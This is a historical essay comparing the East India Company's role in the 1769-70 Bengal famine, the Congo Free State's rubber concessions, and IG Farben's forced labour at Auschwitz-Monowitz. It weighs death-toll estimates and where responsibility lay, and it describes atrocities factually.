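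If a third of the people had died by the time collections recovered, each survivor was paying on average 50 per cent more than before the famine, or about 11 per cent more if only a tenth had died. Hastings took credit for the recovery and admitted that it had required harsh methods. He also reported in his letter that the Council had leased out the revenue of more districts on rising terms, with reductions for the famine in only one or two subdivisions of Hooghly, the district north of Calcutta.

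### Grain trading and relief

In 1771 the *Annual Register* in London printed a letter from Calcutta that accused Company men of profiting from the shortage. Its anonymous author, a Company employee, wrote that his colleagues had bought up rice as soon as the drought threatened, at 120 to 140 seers for a rupee, and later sold it at 15. A seer is about two pounds, so the selling price roughly matches the one Hunter gives for the early months of the famine. The buying price seems very low for a year when rice was already expensive, so the author may have exaggerated the profit.

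The directors took the charge seriously enough to write several times demanding names, and they suspected "persons of some rank" in their own service. According to other reports, the Company's Indian agents stopped boats carrying rice and forced peasants to sell even their seed. Nobody investigated properly, so the scale of the trading remains unknown.

The Council acted against hoarding and banned the export of grain. Hunter thought the measures against hoarding made matters worse. He argued that if merchants had been free to store rice at harvest, prices would have risen at once and people would have eaten less from the beginning, so the stock would have lasted longer. Instead, rice stayed at three farthings a pound in the first months and later rose to twopence, and to fourpence in places. Hunter's argument is plausible for families who could afford rice, but early high prices would not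 have helped those who had no money left.

The Company provided little relief. It set its contribution for six months at £4,000 and expected Indian notables to cover anything beyond that; they gave £4,700. The highest total that Hunter could find for the Company, including relief in the western districts, was £9,000, less than 1 per cent of the land revenue it collected in 1769–70. One provincial council approved ten shillings' worth of rice a day for 400,000 starving people. The managers of the relief fund also made a profit of £6,759 by selling imported rice.

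A Company official in Bihar asked the Council to move a brigade out of his province so that the poor could have the grain the soldiers were eating. The Council refused, citing the directors' orders and the hot season. It did send two battalions and some cavalry to Buxar, which was itself in one of the worst-hit areas, and presented the move to the emperor as a gesture of support.

### How many people died

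Hastings travelled through much of Bengal in 1772 and estimated a loss of "at least one-third of the inhabitants". Hunter applied that share to a population of about thirty million and arrived at ten million dead. Borah's recent dissertation, *The Total History of the Bengal Famine of 1769-70*, still gives approximately ten million.

Both the population and the death rate in this calculation are poorly supported. Nobody had counted the population, and Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, dates systematic mortality statistics in India only to the 1860s. Hunter's thirty million is the upper end of an estimate of 24 to 30 million made some twenty years after the famine. Clive had claimed twenty million subjects in 1769, and Srivastava puts the number of Bengalis the Company began taxing in 1765 at ten million. If a third died, the toll would be just under seven million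 using Clive's figure and a little over three million using Srivastava's. The traditional range of seven to ten million deaths is therefore about what one gets by applying the same death rate to populations of twenty and thirty million.

The death rate is doubtful too. In the Council's letter of May 1770, "above one-third" referred to Purnea, one of the districts that suffered most. Another official return, in June, put the dead at six in every sixteen inhabitants, but it was also an estimate made during the famine. The south-east of Bengal had a fair harvest and exported grain. Some of the missing peasants had left rather than died, since the Council wrote of "mortality and desertion" to explain why revenue farmers, who had contracted to collect the tax, could not get their rents.

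These facts support the lower estimates of around one million deaths. That would be one in thirty people by Hunter's estimate of the population, or one in ten by Srivastava's. The large harvests of 1771 to 1773 also fit a lower toll, because they needed enough surviving workers to plant and cut them, though the low price of grain in 1772 could equally mean that there were fewer people to feed.

Yet a million looks too low if the larger population figures are roughly right. Officials in different districts independently reported enormous losses, and in some districts twenty thousand people were dying each month. The commissioners who toured the province in 1772 found good land abandoned. John Shore, who had arrived in Calcutta as a young official during the famine, still thought the country was only half populated in 1789. A toll of several million fits these reports best. Ten million is better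 treated as an upper limit, and any precise number is a guess because the famine was "massive but poorly documented", as History Ireland's *Demographic crisis* puts it.

### How far the Company was responsible

Drought caused the shortage, and poor transport made it much deadlier. Carrying rice overland cost so much that even a large harvest could ruin the farmers who grew it, and districts used separate currencies that could be exchanged elsewhere only at a heavy loss. Hunter believed that little could help once a famine had begun in such a country. He compared the famine of 1769–1770 with that of 1866, when the British Crown ruled Bengal. Railways, canals and an open grain trade fed most of the province in 1866, but bad roads and the monsoon cut off Orissa, and replacing the Company with the state did not by itself prevent mass death from starvation there.

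The Company was also short of cash. In September 1769 the Calcutta treasury held only £3,482, and silver was so scarce that trade had almost stopped. The shortage helps explain why the Council did not buy grain abroad, but it is a poor excuse for the tax demand, which took still more silver from people who needed it to buy food.

Local officials had been sending warnings for months, although some British writers blamed the Bengalis for suffering quietly, and Hunter thought their reserve had misled the Council. The Council discounted the warnings partly because revenue officials had a reason to exaggerate, since collecting the tax in a bad year earned them more credit. That may excuse its slowness in the autumn of 1769, but it does not explain why the Council raised the revenue demand in April 1770. In February it had written that it could not "with any regard to justice or consequences, insist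 on" the full demand.

Adam Smith blamed both the Company's measures and the fact that merchants were governing Bengal. In *The Wealth of Nations* (1776), he wrote that the drought might have caused only a dearth, and that restrictions the Company's servants placed on the rice trade had perhaps helped to turn it into a famine. He also argued that a sovereign who lives off taxes gains when the country prospers, while merchants gain by buying cheaply and keeping competitors out, which impoverishes the country. Smith thought the Company's men kept the habits of merchants after they became sovereigns. Most of them also meant to go home with a fortune, after which Bengal's ruin would not affect them.

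Smith's argument fits the Company's grain trading well but its tax collection less well. The Company was acting as a government when it demanded a normal year's revenue from starving peasants, and it damaged its own future income. The directors' distance and the pressure to keep money coming in probably explain this demand better than commercial calculation does. A state at war might have done the same.

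Only part of the Company's conduct counts as mass atrocity. There is no sign that anyone in the Company wanted Bengalis dead, so the famine was not genocide. The thin relief and the failure to prepare were neglect, and British officials of the time did not think a government owed its subjects much more. Collecting the tax was different because it was an action the Company took against people and could have stopped. By May 1770 at the latest, the Council knew that people were dying in enormous numbers, yet it kept the higher tax demand in place. The Council accepted these deaths, and lethal mistreatment on that scale meets the definition of mass atrocity. Drought would still have killed a great many people if the Council had suspended the tax, and how many would have been saved is unknown.

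### Parliament's response

News of the famine reached British readers mainly through a few letters that newspapers reprinted repeatedly. Morrisette finds that the first concern was the price of Company stock, and that debate only gradually turned to the Company's conduct. The historian David Arnold argues that critics worried less about Bengalis than about the Company's corruption spreading to Britain. Morrisette replies that a small but vocal group saw the famine as a humanitarian disaster, though part of his case is inference about how readers "must have" reacted to descriptions of corpses in the streets.

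Parliament acted when the Company ran out of money. By about 1770 the Company could no longer pay the £400,000 it owed the state each year. Srivastava blames this on corruption, wars and Dutch smugglers who had taken its tea trade in America, while Borah argues that the famine led to the international financial crisis of 1772. Lord North, the prime minister, offered to rescue the Company if it accepted a governor-general and closer supervision. Srivastava puts the rescue at £1.5 million. The directors protested that Parliament was infringing "sacred rights" and at one point said they would rather refuse the money.

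In 1773 Parliament resolved that the Company's military and civil powers belonged by right to the state, and the Act of that year made Hastings governor-general. But North did not press the question of who owned Bengal. He also left the monopoly alone, because it was the main way to bring Indian wealth to Britain. Parliament had also investigated Clive's fortune and cleared him.

The India Act of 1784 went further, setting up six commissioners to control Indian affairs alongside the directors and forbidding the Company to pursue schemes of conquest. But supervision from London remained weak. Sending a letter and receiving an answer took ten months, and when the Act required cuts in the number of Indian posts, the directors left the details to Hastings because they could not work out what the posts were worth.

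Edmund Burke defended the Company's charter in 1767, but by the 1780s he had turned against the Company, and in 1786 he began the effort to impeach Hastings. When the trial opened before the House of Lords in February 1788, he said the Company had behaved "more like an army going to pillage the people" than a trader. He argued on constitutional grounds that Parliament had never given the Company absolute power and could not have done so, which made the Company a subordinate sovereign whose officers had to answer for how they ruled. Hastings had claimed that his rights over Benares, a state on the Ganges, came from Mughal custom, not from any British Act. Burke answered that no Mughal emperor had given an official unlimited power either, and that the same law of nations applied in Asia as in Europe.

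The Lords acquitted Hastings in 1795 after a seven-year trial. He had taken charge of Bengal only after the famine, so even a conviction would not have punished anyone for the decisions of 1769 and 1770. Muhammad Reza Khan, who had himself accused the Company's English servants of abuses, was the only high official tried for trading in grain during the famine, and he was also acquitted.

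## The Congo Free State and its rubber companies

From 1885 to 1908, Leopold II, king of the Belgians, in effect personally owned most of what is now the Democratic Republic of the Congo. His Congo Free State covered about 2.35 million square kilometres, more than seventy times the area of Belgium. Leopold gave private companies the sole right to exploit large parts of it. They made the inhabitants collect wild rubber, and when deliveries fell short they took families hostage and flogged or shot people. The population of the whole territory probably fell by one to five million, mostly through disease, hunger and a drop in births. Leopold both granted the concessions and held a large share of the companies, whereas in Bengal the government in London had at least been separate from the East India Company it was supposed to control.

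### A state that belonged to a king

Most Belgian politicians thought colonies were expensive and risky, so Leopold pursued one on his own account. He set up an association with scientific and anti-slavery aims, and in 1878 he hired the explorer Henry Morton Stanley to build stations along the Congo River and sign treaties with local rulers. *The making of the Congo question* (Bevernage, 2018) states that these treaties were often forced and that Leopold also used armed conquest. At the Berlin Conference of 1884–1885, Leopold promised to suppress slavery and keep the territory open to traders of all nations, and the powers recognised him as sovereign of a new independent country. According to *Concessions, Violence, and Indirect Rule* (Lowes and Montero, 2021), Britain, France and Germany accepted this to avoid a conflict with each other.

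The Free State and Belgium had no formal legal tie except a shared king. In practice, though, the Belgian government helped with money and logistics, many Belgians worked in the Congo, and much of the revenue ended up in Belgium. But Leopold ruled the Congo by decree, as an absolute monarch, and the Belgian parliament had no part in making its laws.

This removed a weak safeguard present in the earlier cases. The Dutch and English companies had to renew their charters with a government that had its own interests, whereas the Congo's rubber companies answered to a state whose owner gained from every extra ton of rubber.

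### The domain system and the concessions

Leopold had to keep a visible presence in the Congo to retain his rights there, and this cost more than the ivory trade brought in. In 1891 and 1892 he issued a series of decrees that claimed all "vacant" land for the state, together with the rubber and ivory on it. "Vacant" land included forest and any other uncultivated land. The historian David Van Reybrouck estimates that the decrees covered about 99 per cent of the country. Villagers who gathered rubber in the forest and sold it to independent traders were now selling state property.

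Under the domain system, the state exploited some land itself and granted other land to companies as concessions. Leopold reserved about 250,000 square kilometres, the Crown Domain, for himself. Other areas remained open to traders for the time being, but Lowes and Montero regard the decrees as contrary to the spirit of the Berlin agreement.

The pneumatic tyre came into use at about the same time, and demand for rubber rose sharply. The upper Congo basin had plenty of rubber, but the state had few officials to collect it. In 1892 it gave the Anglo-Belgian India Rubber Company (ABIR) the forest products of the Maringa and Lopori river basins for thirty years. The Société Anversoise du Commerce au Congo, or Anversoise, received the Mongala basin, further north, for fifty years. ABIR had police powers within its concession, and the state agreed to supply guns, ammunition and soldiers to help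 it set up its posts.

British investors provided most of ABIR's initial capital and held 1,880 of its 2,000 ordinary shares. The state held half of the 2,000 separate profit-sharing certificates, which paid out from any profit left after a 6 per cent dividend. In 1898 the company wound itself up and re-formed in the Free State, partly to avoid Belgian taxes and regulations. The state then held 1,000 of the new company's 2,000 shares. Lowes and Montero call Leopold a majority stakeholder in both ABIR and the Anversoise, although the recorded holding in ABIR was exactly half. The state also collected 2 per cent of the companies' profits and a duty on rubber exports.

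### How the companies obtained rubber

Most of what historians know about daily life in the ABIR concession comes from the work of Robert Harms, which Lowes and Montero also use. The company opened posts along the rivers and put one or two European agents in charge of each. The agents counted the adult men in the surrounding villages and demanded about four kilograms of dried rubber from each man every two weeks. Legally, this was a tax. The company paid for the rubber, usually in goods such as knives, beads or salt, but much too little to persuade anyone to do the work.

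The rubber came from *Landolphia*, a vine that grew sparsely in the forest. A collector cut into the vine, sometimes high in a tree, and waited for the sap to drip into a pot. As the vines near the villages died, men had to walk further to fill the same quota. Around Baringa, in ABIR's territory, they spent about ten days out of every fourteen in the forest. The villages also had to feed the posts. The men were not there to clear new fields, so women went on planting exhausted ones.

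An agent earned a basic salary of 1,800 francs a year plus a 2 per cent commission on rubber. In 1903 the agent at Bongandanga received 16,800 francs in commission, about nine times the basic salary. The company expected the agents it hired to increase production by half a ton to three tons a month, and it deducted the lost profit from their pay if they missed their target. These terms gave agents strong reasons to raise the quota. Because they normally signed on for three years, they had very little reason to care whether there would still be vines, or healthy villagers, ten years later.

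The agents relied on armed African guards known as sentries. Each new post had 25 to 80 sentries with modern rifles, and another 65 to 100 with older guns lived in the villages at the villagers' expense. The companies recruited men from other parts of the Congo because they would be readier to use violence against the local people. Sentries who failed to enforce the quota risked a fine of up to half their wages, a flogging or prison. One sentry in each village became its *kapita*, or head sentry. He gathered a bodyguard of eight to ten men and established his authority by humiliating the existing headmen, for example by making them carry soil and rubbish alongside slaves.

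When a man brought in too little rubber, the sentries might seize his family and hold them until he made up the shortfall. They usually left the man free because he could not collect rubber in prison. Later, agents more often locked up the village chief, and in July 1902 one post was holding forty-four chiefs. In 1899 the posts at Bongandanga and Mompono each recorded three to ten prisoner deaths a day. Sentries and agents also whipped people with the *chicotte*, a strip of dried hippopotamus hide, burned them with gum from the copal tree, and killed them.

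If the villagers fought back, the company could call on the Force Publique, the Free State's army. Leopold had organised it in 1888, and by the late 1890s it had more than 19,000 soldiers and consumed more than half the state's budget. In ABIR's concession, a state police commander put down revolts and punished villages that fell behind, and the company paid bonuses to commanders who did this well. In the Crown Domain and other areas under direct state control, the army enforced the rubber tax itself. Company men did most of the routine killing inside the concessions, but they depended on the state's weapons and soldiers. Whether these deaths count as state or private killing is discussed in the later comparison of cases.

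### Cartridges and severed hands

European officers worried that their soldiers would waste ammunition on hunting or save it for a mutiny, so they demanded a human hand for every bullet fired, as proof that the soldier had used it to kill someone. Soldiers smoked the hands to preserve them until a European could count them. In 1899 William Sheppard, an American missionary, saw eighty-one right hands over a fire near the Kasai River, and a chief allied with the state told him that the hands were there to show how many people his men had killed.

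Soldiers had to account for each cartridge with a severed hand, which gave them a reason to mutilate people. Some who had shot an antelope, or missed, cut a hand from a living person to make up the number. E. V. Sjöblom, a Swedish missionary, reported in 1897 that one state officer paid for hands in brass rods, the local currency.

Van Reybrouck and two other historians of the period, Jean Stengers and Daniël Vangroenweghe, reject the common belief, encouraged by photographs of mutilated survivors, that amputation was the standard punishment for bringing in too little rubber. They connect the practice mainly with the control of ammunition, and think that most living victims were people whom soldiers had shot and taken for dead. Some amputations of living people were certainly deliberate. One witness told the British consul Roger Casement that sentries had cut off his mother's hands while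 she was alive and beheaded her two days later. The historians are probably right that there was no general policy of amputation, but this does little to reduce the guilt of the officers who had set up a system for counting corpses.

Ammunition supplies give some idea of the scale of the violence. In 1903 a single ABIR post received 17,600 rifle cartridges, a very large number for a post meant to trade in rubber. Sentries also used cartridges for hunting and in fights where they hit nobody, so the figure does not measure deaths.

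### Profit and exhaustion

The Free State's income from state land rose from about 150,000 francs in 1890 to more than 18 million in 1901, mostly because of rubber. ABIR's output increased from 70 tons in 1895 to 410 tons in 1898, while the price also went up. The company's accounts explain why the business was so profitable:

| ABIR's costs and prices, 1897 | Francs per kilogram |
|---|---|
| Payment to the collectors | 0.25 |
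| Transport | 0.40 |
| Export duty to the Free State | 0.25 |
| Storage | 0.45 |
| Total cost | 1.35 |
| Sale price in Europe | Up to 10 |

The workers received about 2.5 per cent of the rubber's highest sale price. ABIR made 131,340 francs in its first two years and 2,482,697 francs in 1898 alone, when it paid a dividend of 1,100 francs on a 500-franc share. In 1900 the Free State received more than 2.5 million francs from ABIR in dividends and taxes, a tenth of the state's revenue. By one estimate, Leopold personally made 70 million francs from the domain system between 1896 and 1905.

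These profits could not last, because the companies were using up both the vines and the people who tapped them. Villagers afraid of missing a quota cut the vines down and squeezed out the sap, which was quicker than tapping. Some destroyed vines in the hope that ABIR would leave once the rubber was gone. Within eighteen months of the post opening at Basankusu, ABIR's headquarters, no vines were left within ten kilometres. The company banned destructive harvesting and planted new vines, but it kept the quotas that drove people to cut vines down. Its profits had begun to fall by 1904.

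To make a profit, the rubber companies needed the local men alive, whereas on Banda the VOC emptied the islands to secure a monopoly and then had to bring in slaves. The rubber companies' system was so lethal because each man's labour cost them almost nothing and they could take their profits before the damage reduced their income.

### Exposure and annexation

In 1890, before the rubber system existed, George Washington Williams, an American Civil War veteran, published an open letter to Leopold about abuses in the Congo. Over the next decade, Protestant missionaries sent home reports of killings and mutilations. The Free State responded by denying the accusations and attacking the witnesses.

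Edmund Morel worked for Elder Dempster, a Liverpool shipping line that carried the Free State's cargoes, and used trade figures to compare what left the Congo with what went in. The ships brought back rubber and ivory of great value, while much of their outward cargo was guns and ammunition. Since the Congolese were receiving so little in exchange, Morel concluded that somebody must be forcing them to work. Unlike a missionary's account, the trade records were hard to dismiss as a misunderstanding or a grudge, though they could not show who had died. Morel left the company to campaign full-time and founded the Congo Reform Association.

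In May 1903 the House of Commons passed a resolution condemning the Free State, and the Foreign Office sent Casement, its consul at Boma, up the river to investigate. He spent two and a half months on the upper Congo that summer and could compare many of the places he saw with how they had been when he visited in 1887. One riverside settlement had shrunk from 4,000 or 5,000 people to no more than 500. In its villages, 240 men, women and children had to supply a state wood-cutting post with 380 cassava loaves every six days, weighing between 1,700 pounds and a ton in total, for 19 francs in all. The post had about thirty workers, and people said that the surplus went to the crews of passing steamers. The state was making these ruinous demands on its own account, not for a rubber company.

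Under international pressure, Leopold appointed a commission of inquiry in 1904. Its three members were Edmond Janssens, a senior Belgian prosecutor; Giacomo Nisco, an Italian who was acting president of the Free State's appeal court; and Edmund de Schumacher, a Swiss jurist. Critics objected that the decree appointing them put them under the Free State's instructions and gave them limited powers. The commissioners were in the Congo from October 1904 to February 1905. They largely followed Casement's route and heard testimony from missionaries, company agents and Congolese witnesses.

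The report by Janssens, Nisco and colleagues (1905), published in the Free State's official gazette, confirmed many of the accusations. Arthur Conan Doyle quoted long passages from it in *The Crime of the Congo*, his 1909 book against Leopold. In one passage, the commissioners cited a list of 142 ABIR sentries whom villagers had killed or wounded within seven months. They assumed that many of these attacks were revenge, and took them as a sign of how much bloodshed the sentries had caused. They added that the agents who appeared before them "did not even attempt to deny the charges" against the sentries.

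The Spectator (1905) pointed out that such a commission was bound to make every allowance for the state, which made its findings more damaging. This is a good reason to trust what the commissioners admitted about ABIR, but not to treat their omissions as evidence that nothing happened. The Congo Reform Association's *Evidence laid before the Congo Commission of Inquiry* (1905) gave British readers evidence from eight places and described what had happened in ABIR's concession since the commissioners left.

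Historians disagree about how much the report achieved. Stengers called it the direct origin of Belgium's takeover, while some defenders of Leopold still treat it as an acquittal. Bevernage finds it too ambiguous to have been a decisive revelation, because much of it concerned the supposed character of the Congolese and how they might behave in future, rather than what had happened to them. He thinks it had an indirect influence by turning the scandal into a matter of colonial reform, which brought more of the Belgian elite into the discussion and let Belgium take over without incriminating its king.

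ABIR and the Anversoise gave up control of their concessions in 1906, partly because of publicity, but also because the rubber was nearly exhausted and ABIR faced more and more revolts. The state took over rubber collection in ABIR's territory and continued to pay the company part of the proceeds. In 1911 the two companies merged into a plantation business. Belgium annexed the Congo on 15 November 1908. Conditions then improved considerably, although many of the old officials kept their jobs and a money tax replaced the rubber tax as a way to push people to work for Europeans.

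The concession system also spread to the French Congo, where the government copied it closely. The Company of the Upper Ubangi Sultanates, which ten European shareholders founded in 1899, received 140,000 square kilometres to administer and exploit. It forced the inhabitants to supply rubber and ivory, and its rubber output grew about fifteenfold between 1901 and 1914. The company survived until 1927, almost two decades after the Free State ended.

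### How many people died

Nobody counted the population of the Congo before Leopold took power, and the first census dates from 1924. Every estimate of the loss therefore depends on a guess about how many people lived there in 1885. Most estimates also measure the fall in population rather than the number of deaths, so they include people who crossed into French territory and children who were never born.

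The best-known estimate of the population loss is ten million, which Adam Hochschild popularised in his 1998 book *King Leopold's Ghost*. He relied on a Belgian government commission of 1919 and on local research by the anthropologist Jan Vansina and others, which suggested that about half the population had disappeared. The 1924 census found about ten million people, so a loss of half meant that another ten million were missing. The estimate is weak because it applies this proportion to the whole country. The proportion came largely from the rubber provinces, where the violence was worst, and Free State officials had only scattered posts in much of the remaining territory.

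Vansina later abandoned the estimate that the Congo's population had fallen by half. In later work on the Kuba, a people of the Kasai region, he found that their numbers had grown until about 1900 and then fallen by a quarter by 1919, mainly because of disease. Lowes and Montero still give ten million deaths and cite both Hochschild and Vansina's 2010 book, which makes the number look better supported than it is.

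Sanderson (2022) examined the demographic literature on the Congo between 1885 and 1955. He found that even colonial-era writers were very pessimistic about the population, but had no reliable data. In his thesis, *La démographie du Congo sous la colonisation belge*, he worked backwards from the better statistics of the 1950s. He estimated death rates between 1937 and 1956 from the population's age and sex structure, then calculated earlier population sizes by reversing the births and deaths of each period. He estimated that the Congo had between 10 and 15 million people in 1885.

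In 2020 Sanderson tested three scenarios of decline and concluded that a loss of one to five million was demographically possible. He considered the lower end the most reasonable and the upper end extreme. His method's advantage is that its estimates must be consistent with the population that survived. But the birth and death rates for the 1890s are still assumptions, and a small change in them makes a large difference to the estimate over seventy years.

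| Estimate | Loss of population | How the author reached it |
|---|---|---|
| Casement | 3 million | A contemporary's judgement, which the historian Neal Ascherson thinks too low |
| Hochschild | About 10 million | Applied a loss of one half to the census of 1924 |
| Sanderson | 1 to 5 million | Projected the population back from the 1950s and tested three scenarios |
| Vansina, for the Kuba only | A quarter between 1900 and 1919 | Local sources for one people |

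Sanderson's range is the best available. A loss of ten million would require a population of about twenty million in 1885, and there is very little evidence that it was so large.

Violence probably caused only a minority of the deaths. Vansina estimated that it killed less than 5 per cent of the Kuba and their neighbours, the Kete. If the same share applied to Sanderson's 10 to 15 million people, the total would be at most 500,000 to 750,000. This extrapolation is unreliable, because violence was almost certainly worse in ABIR's territory and less severe in many other regions, but it suggests that direct killing could have claimed hundreds of thousands of lives without being the main cause of the decline.

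Disease killed many more. Sleeping sickness alone may have killed 500,000 people in 1901, and smallpox and dysentery were also widespread. Leopold's officials cited these epidemics in their defence. Casement also listed sleeping sickness as a prominent cause of the population decline, though the people he spoke to put more weight on other causes. Disease and the rubber system overlap as explanations, since the system left people hungry and exhausted, drove them into the forest and moved soldiers between districts. Missionaries reported a "terrible famine" across ABIR's concession in 1900. It is impossible to calculate how many of the sick would have lived under a less brutal government.

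Births also fell. Romaniuk (2013), in *La démographie de la RD du Congo sous le régime du colonialisme*, attributes the depopulation of the Congo between 1885 and 1940 mainly to infertility caused by disease, and criticises the usual emphasis on high mortality. If he is right, much of the population loss came from fewer births, and the death toll would be lower. The regime would still bear some responsibility, because soldiers and sentries who took women in one village after another helped to spread venereal disease. His explanation also covers more than thirty years after the Free State ended, so it does not apply only to Leopold's rule.

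Most historians do not call the deaths genocide, because neither Leopold nor the companies set out to destroy any of the Congo's peoples. A minority disagree, including Robert Weisbord, who argues that an attempt to eliminate part of a people is enough. The sentries killed many people deliberately, but they did so to frighten the survivors into the forest. Hunger and disease killed far more people, and the state and the companies accepted most of these deaths. Leopold had Casement's report by 1904 at the latest, and the companies kept their concessions for another two years.

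### Effects on either side of the concession borders

Lowes and Montero investigated whether the companies did lasting damage. The companies might have chosen areas that were already different, so comparing former concessions with the rest of the country would prove little. Lowes and Montero instead relied on how the state had drawn the borders. Europeans had explored little of the interior by 1892, so the contracts defined the ABIR and Anversoise concessions by the basins of major rivers. Two neighbouring villages with similar soil, climate and customs could therefore end up on different sides of a border that neither had influenced.

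The researchers used a regression discontinuity design. They estimated how an outcome such as schooling changed with distance from the border, separately on each side, and then measured the jump at the border. If nothing else changes suddenly there, the jump is the effect of having been inside a concession. Rainfall, elevation, malaria risk and what is known of population density before the concessions showed no significant jump.

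The rubber companies left after fourteen years, but people in their former concessions were still worse off a century later. Using household surveys from 2007 and 2014, Lowes and Montero compared people just inside the old concession borders with people just outside. Those inside had about 1.4 fewer years of education, when the average was around five, and were about 26 per cent less wealthy, measured by what their households owned. Their children were also shorter for their age, by about nine percentile points.

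River basins might differ from their surroundings for other reasons, so Lowes and Montero ran the same comparison for the other large basins in the country. The gaps at the concession borders were bigger than those at most of the other basins' borders. Migration is harder to rule out. If the most capable families fled during the rubber years, the villages they left would be poorer today even if the companies had done no other lasting harm. There are no records of who moved, but Lowes and Montero calculate that such migration would have had to be very common to explain the whole result.

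Villages outside the concessions were also under Leopold's rule. In the Crown Domain, south of ABIR, the state's soldiers collected rubber by force. The comparison therefore measures the additional harm of being in a concession and probably understates the total damage of the rubber system. It also cannot separate the effect of private ownership from that of more intensive rubber collection, since the two companies held land where the state expected a lot of rubber.

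To find out why the effects lasted, Lowes and Montero asked 520 people in Gemena, a town on the edge of the old Anversoise concession, about the villages their families came from. Chiefs in villages inside the former concessions were 35 percentage points less likely to have been elected, and they did less to maintain roads and schools or settle disputes. Before the companies came, chiefs had inherited their position almost everywhere on both sides of the border, so villages outside the concessions had since moved towards elections while many inside had kept their ruling families. People with roots inside the concessions were still more trusting and more willing to share money, perhaps because their families had learned to rely on each other when chiefs gave them no protection.

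## IG Farben at Auschwitz

In 1941 the German chemical company IG Farben began building a factory for synthetic rubber and fuel about six kilometres from the Auschwitz concentration camp in occupied Poland. The factory never produced any rubber. Farben hired prisoners by the day from the SS, the Nazi organisation that ran the camps. It had no legal power to hold or punish anyone, whereas the Congo's rubber companies had their own armed guards and ABIR had police powers. Estimates of how many prisoners died range from ten thousand to thirty thousand.

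Six chemical firms, including BASF, Bayer and Hoechst, merged in 1925 to form IG Farben, the largest company in Germany. According to the Fritz Bauer Institute's exhibition catalogue, *I.G. Farben and the Buna-Monowitz Concentration Camp*, Farben helped pay for the Nazi Party's election campaign in 1933 and gave millions to Nazi causes in the years that followed. It also dismissed its Jewish employees and directors, made them resign or moved them abroad.

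Some IG Farben managers worked inside the government. In 1936 Carl Krauch, a board member, took a team of Farben staff into the state agency for replacing imported raw materials. He later became Hermann Göring's plenipotentiary for chemical production, while keeping his positions and salary at Farben. The regime's targets for synthetic materials matched Farben's own research and investment plans, so it is hard to separate the state's demands from the company's wishes.

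### Why Farben chose Auschwitz

Farben patented a synthetic rubber called Buna in 1929 but stopped making it during the Depression because it cost too much. The Nazi government wanted rubber that did not depend on imports, and Farben opened plants at Schkopau in 1937 and Hüls in 1940. It also started one near Breslau, in Lower Silesia, but work there stopped in July 1940. Schmaltz (2009) explains that government planners expected the occupation of the Netherlands to give Germany natural rubber from the Dutch East Indies. They revived the idea of an eastern plant after Germany lost the Battle of Britain.

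On 2 November 1940 the Ministry of Economics approved the expansion and told Farben to find a site in Silesia. Otto Ambros, the company's expert on Buna, recommended the flat land beside the town of Oświęcim, which the Germans called Auschwitz. The site had a railway, nearby coal mines and water from the Vistula, and British bombers could not reach it.

None of these advantages depended on the concentration camp. Piotr Setkiewicz, head of research at the Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum, says in its *Auschwitz III-Monowitz camp* that Farben first expected to hire workers from the surrounding villages. But the authorities had already sent many Polish farmers to work in Germany, and they planned to expel the town's Jews, about half its population. Someone, probably at the local employment office, suggested using camp prisoners, and Farben opened talks with the SS in about February 1941.

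The American judges who tried Farben's directors after the war heard sharply conflicting evidence about the camp's role in the choice of site. In their judgment, under the heading *Auschwitz and Fuerstengrube*, they concluded that the camp was an important factor but perhaps not the decisive one, and that Farben planned from the beginning to use the camp's prisoners. This fits the order of events that Setkiewicz describes. The company would probably have wanted the site anyway, but it had no realistic plan for building there without forced labour.

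### The agreement with the SS

Farben and the SS agreed terms in Berlin in March 1941. The company paid the SS three Reichsmarks a day for an unskilled prisoner and four for a skilled one, and the prisoners received nothing. Setkiewicz puts three marks at about half of a German construction worker's pay, while the Fritz Bauer Institute estimates that Farben paid about a third less than the standard wage in the region. Farben also paid for food and barracks, which Peter Hayes, a historian of German business, estimates cost German companies generally a fraction of a mark per prisoner per day (Hayes 1998, *Profits and Persecution*). He estimates that the SS earned some 20 million marks from the Farben site. At the agreed rates, that would pay for five to seven million days of work.

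Heinrich Himmler, the head of the SS, also wanted building materials, because the SS could not get enough bricks, cement and iron to expand the camp and hoped Farben would supply them. Rudolf Höss, the commandant of Auschwitz, was less enthusiastic. Fritz ter Meer, a Farben director, recalled that Höss wanted the prisoners to do their work for the factory inside his own camp, according to a passage of the judgment in the Mazal Library. If ter Meer was telling the truth, the pressure to bring prisoners to the building site came from the company and from Himmler's staff in Berlin.

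The first few hundred prisoners arrived in April 1941. For a time they walked from the main camp and back, which exhausted them and let the townspeople see their condition. Farben then paid for a train, but it could carry only about two thousand people. In mid-1942 typhus broke out in the main camp and in Birkenau, the larger camp nearby where the SS was installing gas chambers. The SS closed the camps, and the supply of prisoners stopped.

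Farben's managers responded by offering the SS one of the barrack camps they were building for civilian workers. It stood beside the factory on the site of Monowice, a Polish village whose residents the Germans had expelled. The managers planned for new prisoners to go there directly from the deportation trains, so that they could not bring typhus from Auschwitz. Höss ignored this part of the plan and registered them in his own camps first. The Monowitz camp received its first 600 prisoners in October 1942, according to *Forced Labor at the I.G. Farben Factory in Auschwitz* by BASF, one of Farben's successor companies. Monowitz was the first concentration camp on a private company's land.

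Farben built the barracks at Monowitz, eventually sixty, and supplied an extra portion of thin soup. The SS ran and guarded the camp, with help from Farben's security men at the factory gates. In September 1944 there were 439 SS men and about ten thousand prisoners. So few guards could not supervise all the work, and the SS relied on Kapos, prisoners it had put in charge of others. During the day the Kapos took many of their instructions from Farben's foremen.

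### How the work killed people

Living conditions at Monowitz were slightly better than at Birkenau. The barracks had windows and heating, so prisoners could dry their clothes. Yet Setkiewicz finds that prisoners died at almost the same rate in both camps, and he thinks the work explains this. At Auschwitz and Birkenau some prisoners had jobs in warehouses or workshops, which gave them a better chance of surviving. Nearly everyone at Monowitz did heavy labour outdoors, digging foundations and ditches, laying cables and carrying building materials.

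Imo Moszkowicz, whom the SS deported from Dortmund in 1943, first worked in a group that unloaded cement. Two men in a railway wagon put a sack on a third man's shoulders, and he had to hurry it to the store and come straight back for another. Many died within days. The Fritz Bauer Institute reports that some groups of several hundred prisoners lost as many as thirty people in a day.

Farben's foremen set the pace for the prisoners and had to finish each day's work. When a foreman thought the prisoners were too slow, he complained to the Kapo or an SS man, and the Kapo beat them. Max Faust, the engineer in charge of construction, knew about the beatings and defended them. The Auschwitz-Birkenau Memorial and Museum's *Living conditions and number of victims* quotes his reports to headquarters in Frankfurt, in which he said he opposed beating prisoners to death but added that "achieving the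 appropriate productivity is out of the question without the stick".

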